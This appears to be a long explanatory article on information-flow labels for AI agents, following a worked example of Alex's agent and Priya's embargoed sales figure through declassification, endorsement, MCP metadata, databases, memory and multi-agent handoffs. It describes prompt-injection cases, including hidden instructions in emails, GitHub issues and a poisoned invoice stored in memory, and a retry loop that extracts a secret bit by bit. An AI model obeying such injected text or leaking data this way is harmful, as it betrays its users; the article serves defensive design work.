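By Wednesday afternoon, Alex's agent has read Priya's email, Marco's email and the supplier's paragraph, so everything it writes is untrusted and only Alex may read it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a call fails because the label has too few readers or too little trust, the agent cannot make it pass by reading more.

Someone has to be able to relax a label. This can be done in two ways, both of them deliberate decisions. Declassification lets more people read content than its label allows, and endorsement treats content from an untrusted source as trusted. Each switches off a check that would otherwise apply, so protection can fail at either one. If someone wrongly declassifies Priya's figure, the recipient check will let it through to Marco.

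Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that built-in relaxations are also hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at one run can't tell a harmless release from a leak. In their programming language for agents, every endorsement is an explicit command that a reviewer can find. They also prove that endorsing text can't cause secrets to leak, whatever the attacker writes in it.

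### What to ask of each release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by what information they release, who releases it, and where in the system and when the release happens. They suggest sorting endorsement policies the same way. A policy that addresses only one of these questions can fail badly. Their example is a rule that a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker who asks for different ones each time has all sixteen after four purchases.

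For Alex's agent, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Declassifying the sales figure | Endorsing the supplier's delivery date |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Priya, who set the condition | Alex, whose agent will act on the date |
| What does it cover? | The total, not the rest of the email | The date, not the rest of the paragraph |
| When does it apply? | From Friday | After Alex has confirmed the date by phone |
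| Who must not influence it? | The supplier, or anyone else whose text the agent has read | The supplier, beyond proposing the date |

### Robust declassification

The last row of the table has a formal version. Declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a one-line program, here slightly simplified:

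if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

Suppose a program copies the secret *z* into the public variable *y* when *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the secret is released, and one who can get a different secret copied into *z* controls which secret is released. If neither is possible, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches, so a reviewer needs to check only what the system releases when nobody interferes.

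A password checker has to release a little information, because even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Myers and colleagues describe an attack that gives the checker another secret in place of a password, along with a value the attacker chose. The checker's result then reveals whether the two match. Their rule rejects this program because the attacker's value is untrusted and would affect the release.

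The trusted-action rule can give agents robust declassification. Costa and colleagues argue that a release to someone outside the reader list can be assumed intentional if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send the message or anything in it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore let a message through if it passes either the trusted-action rule or the recipient check. The exception in Microsoft's sample rule for Teams is based on the same reasoning.

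This assumption can fail because a model can misread a trusted instruction. When Shane Mac's agent posted his bank balance in the wrong Slack channel, no attacker had influenced the agent, so the release could have been robust and still a mistake. A program that asks before any message reaches new readers would catch such errors, but it would also ask more questions.

Full robustness can also be too strict. Myers and colleagues describe a business that sells confidential information and lets each buyer choose one of two items. The buyer's choice affects what the system releases, but the seller doesn't mind. Myers and colleagues allow this by having the program explicitly endorse the choice, and they call the weaker guarantee "qualified robustness". It works here because the buyer can choose only between the two items the seller has offered.

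### Limiting the form of an answer

An agent can limit an outsider's influence by restricting the form of what it takes from a text. A choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight at most three. Free text has no fixed limit. Costa and colleagues add the form of an answer to its label, so a program can distinguish an untrusted yes or no from an untrusted paragraph. A policy might then accept the yes or no but reject the paragraph. FIDES offers this option, but its published tests didn't use it.

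*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents three agents built on this idea. Their quarantined model may send the planning model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list.

- The shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The planning model gets the median scores and the number of reviews.
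- The calendar agent turns an email thread into a list of time slots.
- The bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers, from which other models work out a repair.

No injection succeeded against any of the three. But Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that only supply false information, and a seller who writes enough fake reviews can still raise the median.

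They also argue that a number can't contain an instruction, which is true only of short numbers. Any text can be encoded as one long number, and a capable model may be able to decode it. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for a similar reason. Kravchenko and colleagues go further and reject numbers without an upper limit, which seems the better rule.

Even a one-bit answer can do a lot of harm if an important action depends on it. Suppose the agent asks a quarantined model whether an invoice matches an order, and pays $10,000 if the answer is yes. The supplier only has to corrupt that answer to get the money. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat even a correctly formed answer as untrusted unless whoever runs the system has decided otherwise. It would be safer to use the answer to sort the invoice into a folder, and to have a program compare the amount with the company's own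 record of the order.

Repetition is the other weakness, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal Priya's figure. In general, the answers to *k* questions with *n* possible answers each can reveal up to *k* log₂ *n* bits. Garby and colleagues found this kind of weakness in CaMeL, a defence in which a planning model writes code that handles the untrusted data. CaMeL checks each run of the code, but a loop outside those checks restarts failed runs. Whether a check blocks a run can depend on a secret, so a program that kept retrying could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Any limit therefore has to count every question about the same secret, including retries.

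*SPA* (2026) presents a system that doesn't relax labels for short answers, so an attacker can't use a quarantined model to turn untrusted text into trusted text.

Garby and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much that strictness limits an agent. Their agent can include endorsements in its plan, but it writes the plan before any outside data can influence it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent completed 75% with Qwen3.7-plus when it could endorse data and 62.5% when it couldn't. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 64.6% and 54.2%. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the gain is plausible but not established. Across three models, the agent with endorsements resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were against GPT-5.2, which the researchers didn't test without endorsements.

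### Asking a person

Some text has no safe short form, such as the emailed to-do list whose ten items would each need Alex's approval. Prudentia, the system by Kolluri and colleagues, can instead ask Alex to endorse the whole email when opening it. If Alex agrees, the text counts as trusted, the agent's history stays free of untrusted text, and the agent can complete all ten items without asking again.

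One endorsement covers much more than one approval. If the email has an eleventh item near the bottom, asking the agent to send the supplier last quarter's prices, the endorsement makes that item trusted too. With separate approvals, Alex would see that request on its own, but may not read it after clicking "yes" ten times, an effect known as approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, because their tests assume that the user approves whatever a successful task needs.

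What Alex has to see depends on the decision:

- For an endorsement, the prompt should show the full text as the model will receive it, including anything the sender hid, with the author of each part and the kinds of action the text could then cause.
- For an approval, it should show the exact action, with the amount or the message, and the source that suggested it.
- For a declassification, it should show the exact words that will leave, the people who would learn something new, and whose restriction the release overrides.

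The model shouldn't write the prompt's description of the email, because the email may have influenced the model. Kolluri and colleagues suggest basing the description on the labels and the record of where the data came from, which an attacker can't alter. In Prudentia, a program decides when to ask a question, so injected text can't persuade the agent to skip it.

Prudentia's model has access to the labels and policies, so it can also plan around them, which is how Prudentia beat FIDES by nine percentage points on AgentDojo tasks completed without help. When help was available, Prudentia with o4-mini needed 19.2 interventions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% instead of 75.7%). The reduction was much smaller with o3-mini, from 18.8 interventions to roughly 17. On WASP, Prudentia needed no interventions, while the basic agent needed between 1 and 3.65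 per task because it requested one before every consequential click.

Prudentia lets the user endorse text but not declassify it wholesale. Kolluri and colleagues left that option out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approval of a single call captures the situation better. Alex might be happy to share the sales figure with the finance colleague but not with Marco, and lowering the label on Priya's email would let the agent send it to both.

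*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an especially narrow form of approval. Each approval can be used only once, for a specific sender, destination and message, and is tied to specific versions of the sources. If Priya corrected her figure after Alex approved a message containing it, the approval would no longer apply. The system cannot control what the recipient does with the message.

Designers disagree about whether a model may give such approvals. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model's explanation can point to evidence but can't authorise a release by itself, and *Agent libOS* uses models only to veto an action or refer it to someone else. Kravchenko and colleagues allow a second model to approve calls within preset limits. That would mean fewer questions for Alex, but a model that reads the supplier's text to judge a release can be misled by that text. It therefore seems safer to let models block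 releases than approve them.

### Recovering from a blocked call

Many systems that block a call leave the agent to guess what to try next. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, gives the agent a list of registered ways to proceed, which can include:

1. completing a required earlier step, such as a review that has to come before a payment;
2. getting approval for that one call from a person, a fixed rule or a model;
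3. putting the data through an approved transformation, such as a program that removes secrets;
4. doing the risky reading in a temporary branch of the conversation.

The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could use it to remove the label from secrets it had already read. For example, a support agent may need information from a public web page. The branch reads the page, returns a ticket number, a severity and a component name, and is then discarded, so the page's text never enters the main conversation. The form of the answer doesn't make it public or trusted, so someone must decide in advance which label it gets. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo any email it has sent.

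APPA checks a call against the label the agent would have after the call. This matters when a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A program that checked only the agent's label before the call would allow it, and would detect the confidential data only after the email had been sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, 20 office scenarios designed to test recovery, it completed 176 to 180 of 200 runs per model. On AgentThreatBench, 24 tasks with attacks, it completed 64.2% to 76.7%. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Removing the list of remedies cut Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp from 88% to 35%, and removing branches instead cut it to 56.5%, but still no attack succeeded. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the recovery methods helped the system complete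 more tasks.

Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and 26% to 35% of attacks against them succeeded. These results are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both versions and left out rules the scenarios test, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On AgentThreatBench, one FIDES version beat APPA with DeepSeek under ordinary prompts, 72.5% to 64.2%. Its advantage came from memory tasks, where its policy didn't check what went from memory to the user. Under prompts that encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded because of this missing check.

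### Rewriting the text

The agent could write a less sensitive text with its own label instead of relaxing the label on Priya's email. This is still declassification, because the new text comes from restricted material. Someone has to decide that the rewriting removes enough of the sensitive information.

Redaction is easiest to approve when a program removes known fields, such as account numbers, because a person can review the rule once. It works less well on prose. Deleting "$4.2 million" from a report doesn't hide the approximate figure if a later sentence says sales were comfortably above four million.

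Aggregation releases a total or an average instead of the individual values. Sabelfeld and Sands use average salaries as an example of a legitimate release, and ask whether someone could use it to extract a single salary. It's easy to do with two averages. If ten people earn $60,000 on average, and the average rises to $61,000 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer earns

11 × $61,000 − 10 × $60,000 = $71,000

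as long as nobody else's pay has changed. Each average might be harmless alone, so the program has to keep track of what it has already released.

The agent can also tell a recipient only what they need to know. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants time off for a job interview and asks an agent to write to their boss. The agent can leave out the reason, give a vaguer one, or replace it with a plausible false one. The researchers compared these strategies in 792 scenarios with seven models, and had a simulated recipient ask two follow-up questions.

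Follow-up questions made the private detail easier to guess under every strategy, raising the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points for vague answers, 8.3 for omissions and 3.9 for false reasons. A vague answer narrows the possibilities and shows that the writer is holding something back. Omission leaked the least overall in all seven models, but false reasons had the best combined score for privacy and usefulness because the messages were more useful.

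That ranking is a poor guide for a workplace agent because the score doesn't penalise lying. If Alex's agent sent Marco a false sales figure, it could end up in someone's budget and would seem trustworthy because of its source. When Marco asks about the summer party, the agent can say that Alex will decide next week. It should give the same answer whether sales were good or bad, so that Marco can't infer the results from the answer.

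### Labels that expire

Priya's request needs no new decision on Friday, because she made the decision when she wrote it. Sabelfeld and Sands describe policies of this kind, in which a label names a condition and the less restrictive label that applies once the condition is met. For Priya's figure, it might be

{Alex, Priya} → {all staff}, from Friday at 09:00 London time

The second reader list is needed because "not before Friday" doesn't specify who may have the figure afterwards. If Priya doesn't name those people, only her embargo should end on Friday, and Alex should still have to choose the audience.

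A summary that the agent writes on Wednesday should keep the condition along with the current reader list. Otherwise the summary stays restricted to Alex long after the figure is public. When several sources have dates, the program can work out the permitted readers at the time *t* of each check:

readers(*t*) = *R*₁(*t*) ∩ *R*₂(*t*) ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ(*t*)

If the agent combines Priya's figure with a forecast that is confidential until the following Tuesday, the result stays restricted until Tuesday.

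Robust declassification also applies to the condition for lifting a label. The program should take the time from its own clock, so that writing "today is Friday" in the supplier's paragraph has no effect. An embargo that ends "when the results are public" is harder to enforce. A web page reporting the results could be forged, so the program needs confirmation from a source that outsiders can't edit, such as the company's own publishing system.

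An untrusted label shouldn't expire in this way, because the supplier's paragraph doesn't become more reliable with time. Approvals should expire, but their expiry makes the rules stricter rather than looser. If Alex lets the agent send drafts to an outside accountant this week, that permission shouldn't still work in March. When a program can't determine the time, it should keep the embargo in force and treat the permission as expired.

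Priya might also change her mind and move the date to Monday. If she does so on Thursday, a program that looks up the current condition before each message can hold the figure back. If she waits until Friday afternoon, after the agent has posted the figure, changing the label won't help because the team will already know it.

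## Keeping labels attached across tools, databases, memory and other agents

If Priya moves her date to Monday, a program can hold the figure back only if her label is still attached. FIDES keeps labels in the program that runs the agent, next to the conversation history. When the agent enters the figure in an ordinary sales table, the table stores only the number, so the next program to read it gets 4.2 million with no readers, date or author. The label can also disappear when an agent calls a tool on someone else's server, saves a note for next week or gives text to another agent. In each case, the receiving software needs a place for the label and has to act on it.

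### One labelled tool call

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's side (the client) sends a request and the tool's side (the server) returns a result, both in JSON, a text format made of named fields. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server can annotate content with an audience, a priority and the date of its last change. The audience is a role, such as the user or the assistant, so it can't exclude a particular person such as Marco. None of these annotations records whether the text is trustworthy.

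MCP also has a field called `_meta`, where anyone can add data of their own. Microsoft uses it for labels. In one example, an agent asks to post a message in a Teams channel, and the request has two labels:

| Part of the request | Label |
|---|---|
| Whole call | Untrusted, public |
| Text of the message | Trusted; two named users may read it |
| Team and channel | None of their own, so the whole call's label applies |

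Labels like these could arise if the model read a stranger's public text and then posted a stored message without opening it. The stranger may have influenced which channel the model chose but didn't write the message.

A label on one part of the request covers everything nested inside that part. A container with no label takes its label from its contents. The server can also use `_meta` to publish each tool's policy, written in the Rego language, so the client can check the labelled request against it. Here the whole call is untrusted, so the policy applies the recipient check.

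Clients that don't recognise the labels can still use the server, but the labels have no effect on them. The Model Context Protocol project warns on its blog that off-the-shelf clients won't read a `_meta` key they weren't built to handle. Such a client could receive Priya's figure with its label intact and still send the figure to anyone.

The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) documents standard `_meta` keys for tracing, which help a company match log entries from different programs. The keys would help an investigator reconstruct a leak but wouldn't prevent one. The release also lets clients and servers declare optional extensions, which might one day include labels.

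### The Microsoft and GitHub prototypes

The labels that GitHub's MCP server can attach to its results also cover trust. The server labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted, which is a rough guess. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, the server labels the customer's words as trusted.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental option that uses these labels. It keeps one label for the conversation, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to each new call. It enforces policies for selected tools on GitHub's server and doesn't yet support other servers.

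Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, allows finer labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that a tool can return several items, each with its own label. A mail tool could therefore label Priya's words and the supplier's paragraph separately, if it could detect the boundary between them. In Microsoft's example, an issue and the attack hidden in it get the same label because they arrive as one item. The framework has three confidentiality levels: public, private and "user identity", which is for the most sensitive personal data. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental, and it was available only in Python at the time.

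Microsoft lists several shortcomings besides over-tainting. When a call breaks a policy, the user can approve it but doesn't see the full reasoning behind the labels. The quarantined model answers one question at a time and can't hold a longer exchange.

Most MCP servers don't send labels. Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the client and these servers and adds labels. For each tool, someone has to describe the output, write a short function that computes the result's label from the arguments' labels, and either write a policy or choose a built-in one. So far, the gateway supports selected tools from Microsoft's Work IQ servers.

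A simpler but cruder method uses annotations that MCP servers can already attach to their tools, so it doesn't need a separate function for every tool. Under Microsoft's suggested rules, a tool that only reads from a closed system can always run. A tool that reads from the open internet can run only if its arguments are public, because even a search query discloses something to the search engine's operator. Destructive tools may always need the user's approval. The client labels anything from an open-internet tool as untrusted.

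### A proposed standard for labels

Microsoft's labels work only between programs written to use them. SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add similar labels to MCP itself. Morrow's *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) lists five annotations for results, and *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) gives the rules for combining them.

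| Annotation | What it records | After several results |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Sensitivity: low, medium or high | The highest level so far |
| `privateHint` | Whether the data is private | True if it was ever true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether outside sources were involved | True if it was ever true |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Signs of an attack | True if it was ever true |
| `attribution` | Sources of the data | All sources so far |

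Suppose Alex's agent reads Priya's email, marked high-sensitivity and private, and then a public web page, marked low-sensitivity. The conversation now has high sensitivity, counts as private and involves an outside source. Its attribution covers both the mailbox and the web page. Requests can carry annotations too, so the agent can pass these labels to the next tool. A mixed result, such as a list of search hits, can have separate annotations for each item. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy suggests keeping private data away from tools that reach the open internet, a policy that such annotations could support.

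Like any ranked scale, this one can't distinguish Alex from Marco as readers. Because the sensitivity level never falls, a conversation that included the figure on Thursday is still highly sensitive on Friday afternoon, when everyone may know the figure. The agent would have to start a new conversation to remove the restriction.

The trial Python version by kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, is more specific. It distinguishes health, financial and personal data from passwords and other credentials, and records where data comes from and where it may go. Its examples include a clinic's server with eight annotated tools and a case where one agent could leak data to another. The trial version was still awaiting approval in April 2026.

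SEP-1913 was still a draft that month, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The group discussing it can recommend changes but can't adopt them, and it hadn't decided whether tool results should have annotations at all. In late November, the project's index of accepted and final proposals still didn't include SEP-1913, but it did include two proposals that removed sessions from the protocol. A client that applies the "never falls" rule will therefore probably have to track the level itself.

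### What if a server lies?

A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. As gyorgy objects, the same server could just as easily put a false value in `sensitiveHint`. Annotations can provide more information about data from honest servers, but they don't help clients detect dishonest ones. When the first tool annotations were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information that couldn't be trusted.

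Under the specification, every annotation is a hint that clients are not to trust unless they trust the server. A company can therefore rely on labels from its own mail server and ignore those from a server that an employee found online. The MCP project says that in practice most clients trust any server that someone has installed.

The project also answers that hints shouldn't be treated as guarantees. If a tool must not send data out, the company should block the tool's network access, regardless of its annotations.

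A client could also believe an unknown server only when its labels add restrictions. An administrator would set a minimum label for each server, and the client would combine it with whatever the server claims:

label(result) = minimum label for the server ⊔ claimed label

If the minimum is "untrusted, private", a server's claim of "trusted, public" has no effect. A server could still mark everything as highly sensitive, which might stop the agent's work, but the user would notice that and might not notice a leak.

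Labels also can't control what a server does with the data it receives. If the agent sends Priya's figure to a dishonest server with a correct label, the server can discard the label. The recipient check has to happen before the client sends the request, and it has to count whoever runs the server as a reader.

### Labelling the tools

Labels on data have to survive every transfer. SAMOS, the system presented in Ntousakis's master's thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Brown University, 2026), avoids this requirement by labelling the tools instead. Each tool has one label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low. The developer or the company's administrator sets the labels, and every call goes through a gateway that tracks the level of the session.

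Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack in which a public issue contains instructions for the agent to publish private code. Reading the issue gives the session a low level, and the gateway then blocks the agent from opening a private repository. FIDES stops the same attack one step later, when the agent tries to post. The earlier block is safer but prevents more legitimate work. If a customer reports a crash in a public issue, an agent under SAMOS can't look for the cause in private code, even if it plans to tell only Alex.

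SAMOS also has trouble with tools that handle both kinds of data. GitHub's file-reading tool opens public and private repositories alike, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests splitting it into two tools or having it return a label with each file, which brings back labels on data. (Morrow's separate proposal, SEP-1862, might also help. It would let a client ask the server how a tool would behave with particular arguments before calling it.)

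SAMOS assumes that tools behave honestly, but part of its design would limit the damage if they didn't. A tool can declare which network addresses, files and programs it needs, and the company can turn that list into restrictions on the container where the tool runs. A tool that declares no need for a network gets no network access, so if the declaration is false, the tool stops working but can't leak data over the network.

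### A database with mixed rows

A label on a database tool still applies next month, because it doesn't depend on anyone copying it along with the data. But it covers everything the tool can read. Suppose Alex's sales table holds $3.9 million, $4.0 million and $3.7 million for the first three quarters, which all staff may see. The agent now adds Priya's $4.2 million for the fourth. The company could attach labels at three levels:

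| Label on | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Table | All four figures have the same readers | Staff lose the old figures or get the new one early |
| Row | Only the fourth quarter is restricted | Harmless details in that row, such as the closing date, are restricted too |
| Field | Only the $4.2 million is restricted | Every value needs its own label, and someone has to maintain them |

Labels on rows or fields work well when someone looks up a single value, but most queries combine several. The annual total of $15.8 million depends on all four figures, so only Alex and Priya may read it until Friday. If the database leaves out the restricted row for other staff, they get $11.6 million, which they could mistake for the annual total. The database should report that the total is incomplete, although this reveals that a restricted figure exists.

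A query can also leak information about a value without returning it. If Marco's agent asks which quarters had sales above $4 million, the answer is "the fourth". The name of a quarter isn't confidential, but Marco now knows something about Priya's figure. The answer's label must therefore include the labels of every field the query tested or returned. An empty answer needs these labels too, because Marco would learn from it that no quarter's sales exceeded $4 million.

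Even precise labels don't help much if the model reads the whole result. Under Microsoft's rule for nested parts, a result without its own label takes on the labels of everything in it, and the conversation takes on those labels once the model reads the result. Row and field labels are useful only if a program acts on them before the model reads the result, by leaving out restricted rows or replacing restricted values with placeholders. Microsoft expects finer labels to be most useful in this way, since the model could still see the result's structure and harmless parts.

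The database also has to change a value and its label together. Suppose an overnight import replaces the fourth-quarter figure with a revised one, but the import program doesn't update the label column. The revised figure then has a label that someone chose for the old one. If the import replaces the whole row, the label may disappear.

### Memory and search indexes

A search index for an agent usually splits documents into passages so that a search can return only the relevant paragraph. In Priya's case, this could put the sales figure in one passage and "not before Friday" in the next, and a search for sales would then return the figure alone. To prevent this, the indexing program has to copy the email's labels onto every passage.

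An agent's memory has the same problem, since it stores notes and results that the agent may need weeks later. Each entry in a memory or an index should include:

- the permitted readers, with any date or other condition;
- the integrity label, with the possible writers if the system records them;
- the identity of the source, with a hash of the original text;
- the person who set each restriction.

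When the agent retrieves an entry, the program should combine the entry's labels with the conversation's before the model reads the text. It should also check the source for changed restrictions, such as Priya's new date. If the source no longer exists, the program can use the saved labels.

*Trust and sensitivity* documents a simpler memory system. Each record has one of five sensitivity levels, from public to "hyper", and each request includes the highest level the caller may receive. The system leaves out or redacts anything above that level. The limit has to come from software that knows who the user is. If the model could set it, an injected instruction could make it request everything.

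Notes that the agent writes are harder to label precisely. Suppose it saves the note "Strong quarter; party budget probably fine" on Wednesday. Under the cautious rule, the note takes the conversation's full label. Over time, the memory fills with untrusted notes that only Alex may read. Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken when the Agent Framework shortens a long conversation. That seems risky, because a two-line summary can still contain the sales figure, and the weaker label could allow its release without anyone having decided to release it.

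### Paying Monday's invoice on Tuesday

*SPA*, published in August 2026, covers attacks that are stored in an agent's memory and take effect later. In its main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and remember the details. An attacker has put a false bank account and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Even if the agent ignores the instruction, it may still pay the attacker by using the bank account it remembered.

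For each result, SPA stores the value, a label and a description under the same reference. The planning model can read the description, which covers the form of the result, what it represents, why the agent wanted it and which request produced it. The planning model writes the meaning and purpose before any tool runs, so the text of a result, such as an invoice, can't influence them.

On Tuesday, SPA would handle the request like this:

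1. The planning model reads the description of the stored invoice but not the invoice itself.
2. It writes a complete plan, which is to retrieve the invoice and pay it.
3. A program checks the plan before any tool runs. Retrieving the invoice restores its "untrusted" label, and the payment tool requires trusted input.
4. The program rejects the plan. The planning model doesn't get another try, so it can't keep revising the plan until one gets past the check.

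If a plan tries to retrieve something that has no label, the program rejects that plan too.

To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. Using the small model GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 62.5% of tasks without the label checks and 35.3% with them. The checks stopped about 45% of runs, mostly because agents often have to act on outside information.

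The benefit is harder to measure because few attacks worked even without the checks. They succeeded 0.3% of the time without them and 0.2% with them, and at least two of the successes counted against the version with checks came from plans it had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that their attack wasn't a strong test of memory, since it mostly targets tool results the agent reads immediately.

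The results on reuse are more encouraging, because they show that an agent can often find what it needs in memory from a description. With the checks on, the plan retrieved an earlier result 89.9% of the time when a request depended on one that SPA had stored. In the version without checks, letting the planning model read stored values raised task completion by only 3.4 percentage points.

### What to give a second agent

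An attack can also move between agents within minutes. CapFence's *Trust Propagation* describes a chain in which one agent collects a web page, another extracts data from it and a third makes a payment. The payment agent may look trustworthy when it makes the transfer, but the payment details could come from a stranger's page.

cycgraph's *Taint Tracking* documents one way to keep the connection visible. When a search tool saves its results in a memory that several agents share, the software marks them with the name of the server they came from. If a research agent summarises the results and a writing agent turns the summary into a draft, the software marks both new texts as derived from tainted data and records which agent wrote each one. This works because the agents share a memory. When Alex's agent sends Priya's email to a separate program, it has to send the labels too.

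| What to send | For Priya's email | What to assume if it's missing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted readers | Alex and Priya until Friday, then all staff | Only Alex, or nobody if the agent doesn't know whom it works for |
| Trust | Priya's words trusted, supplier's paragraph untrusted | All of it is untrusted |
| Authority | Alex's request for a quarterly report, separate from the email | Nobody has assigned a task, so ask Alex |
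| Source | Priya's email, with a hash | The source is unknown, so the figure doesn't confirm any other copy |

If the first agent read the supplier's paragraph before writing the request for a report, the supplier may have shaped that request, so it needs an untrusted label. A safer design has a program also pass on Alex's original request, so that the second agent can compare it with the first agent's version.

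Both agents also have to interpret the labels the same way. Microsoft's example identifies permitted readers by their ID numbers in a company's directory. An agent at another company can't match those numbers to people, and it may define "high" differently. If the first agent can't confirm that the recipient will enforce Priya's date, it should withhold the figure until Friday.

### Missing and misplaced labels

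The program surrounding the model should write the labels, not the model, because the model may already have read an attacker's text. In a tool call, the model should fill in only the arguments. The program should then add `_meta` and overwrite any labels the model put there.

A label also has to stay with the right piece of content. Microsoft's format identifies content by its position, which works as long as the content stays in the same order. If a label applies to the third search result and the client then sorts the results by date, the label may end up on a harmless page while a private one loses its protection. Giving each item an identifier would prevent this, and a digital signature over the label and a hash of the text would reveal changes to either.

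SPA rejects content without a label, but Microsoft's Agent Framework treats results from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a mail tool, the agent could therefore post Priya's email on a public page without any warning. Microsoft acknowledges that a stricter default may be better and has asked developers what they think.

The strict default is very restrictive while so few tools have labels. If every unlabelled result counted as untrusted and private, one call to an ordinary tool could prevent the agent from doing much else without asking Alex. Under MCP, clients are already supposed to assume the worst about tools without annotations, but many don't, according to a draft by members of the MCP community that Dumbris quotes.

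A company can reduce that burden by first labelling the servers that hold its mail, files and customer records. The software should record everything else as "unlabelled", a separate value that it treats as untrusted and private. Administrators could then see from the log which missing labels block the most work, and label those tools next.
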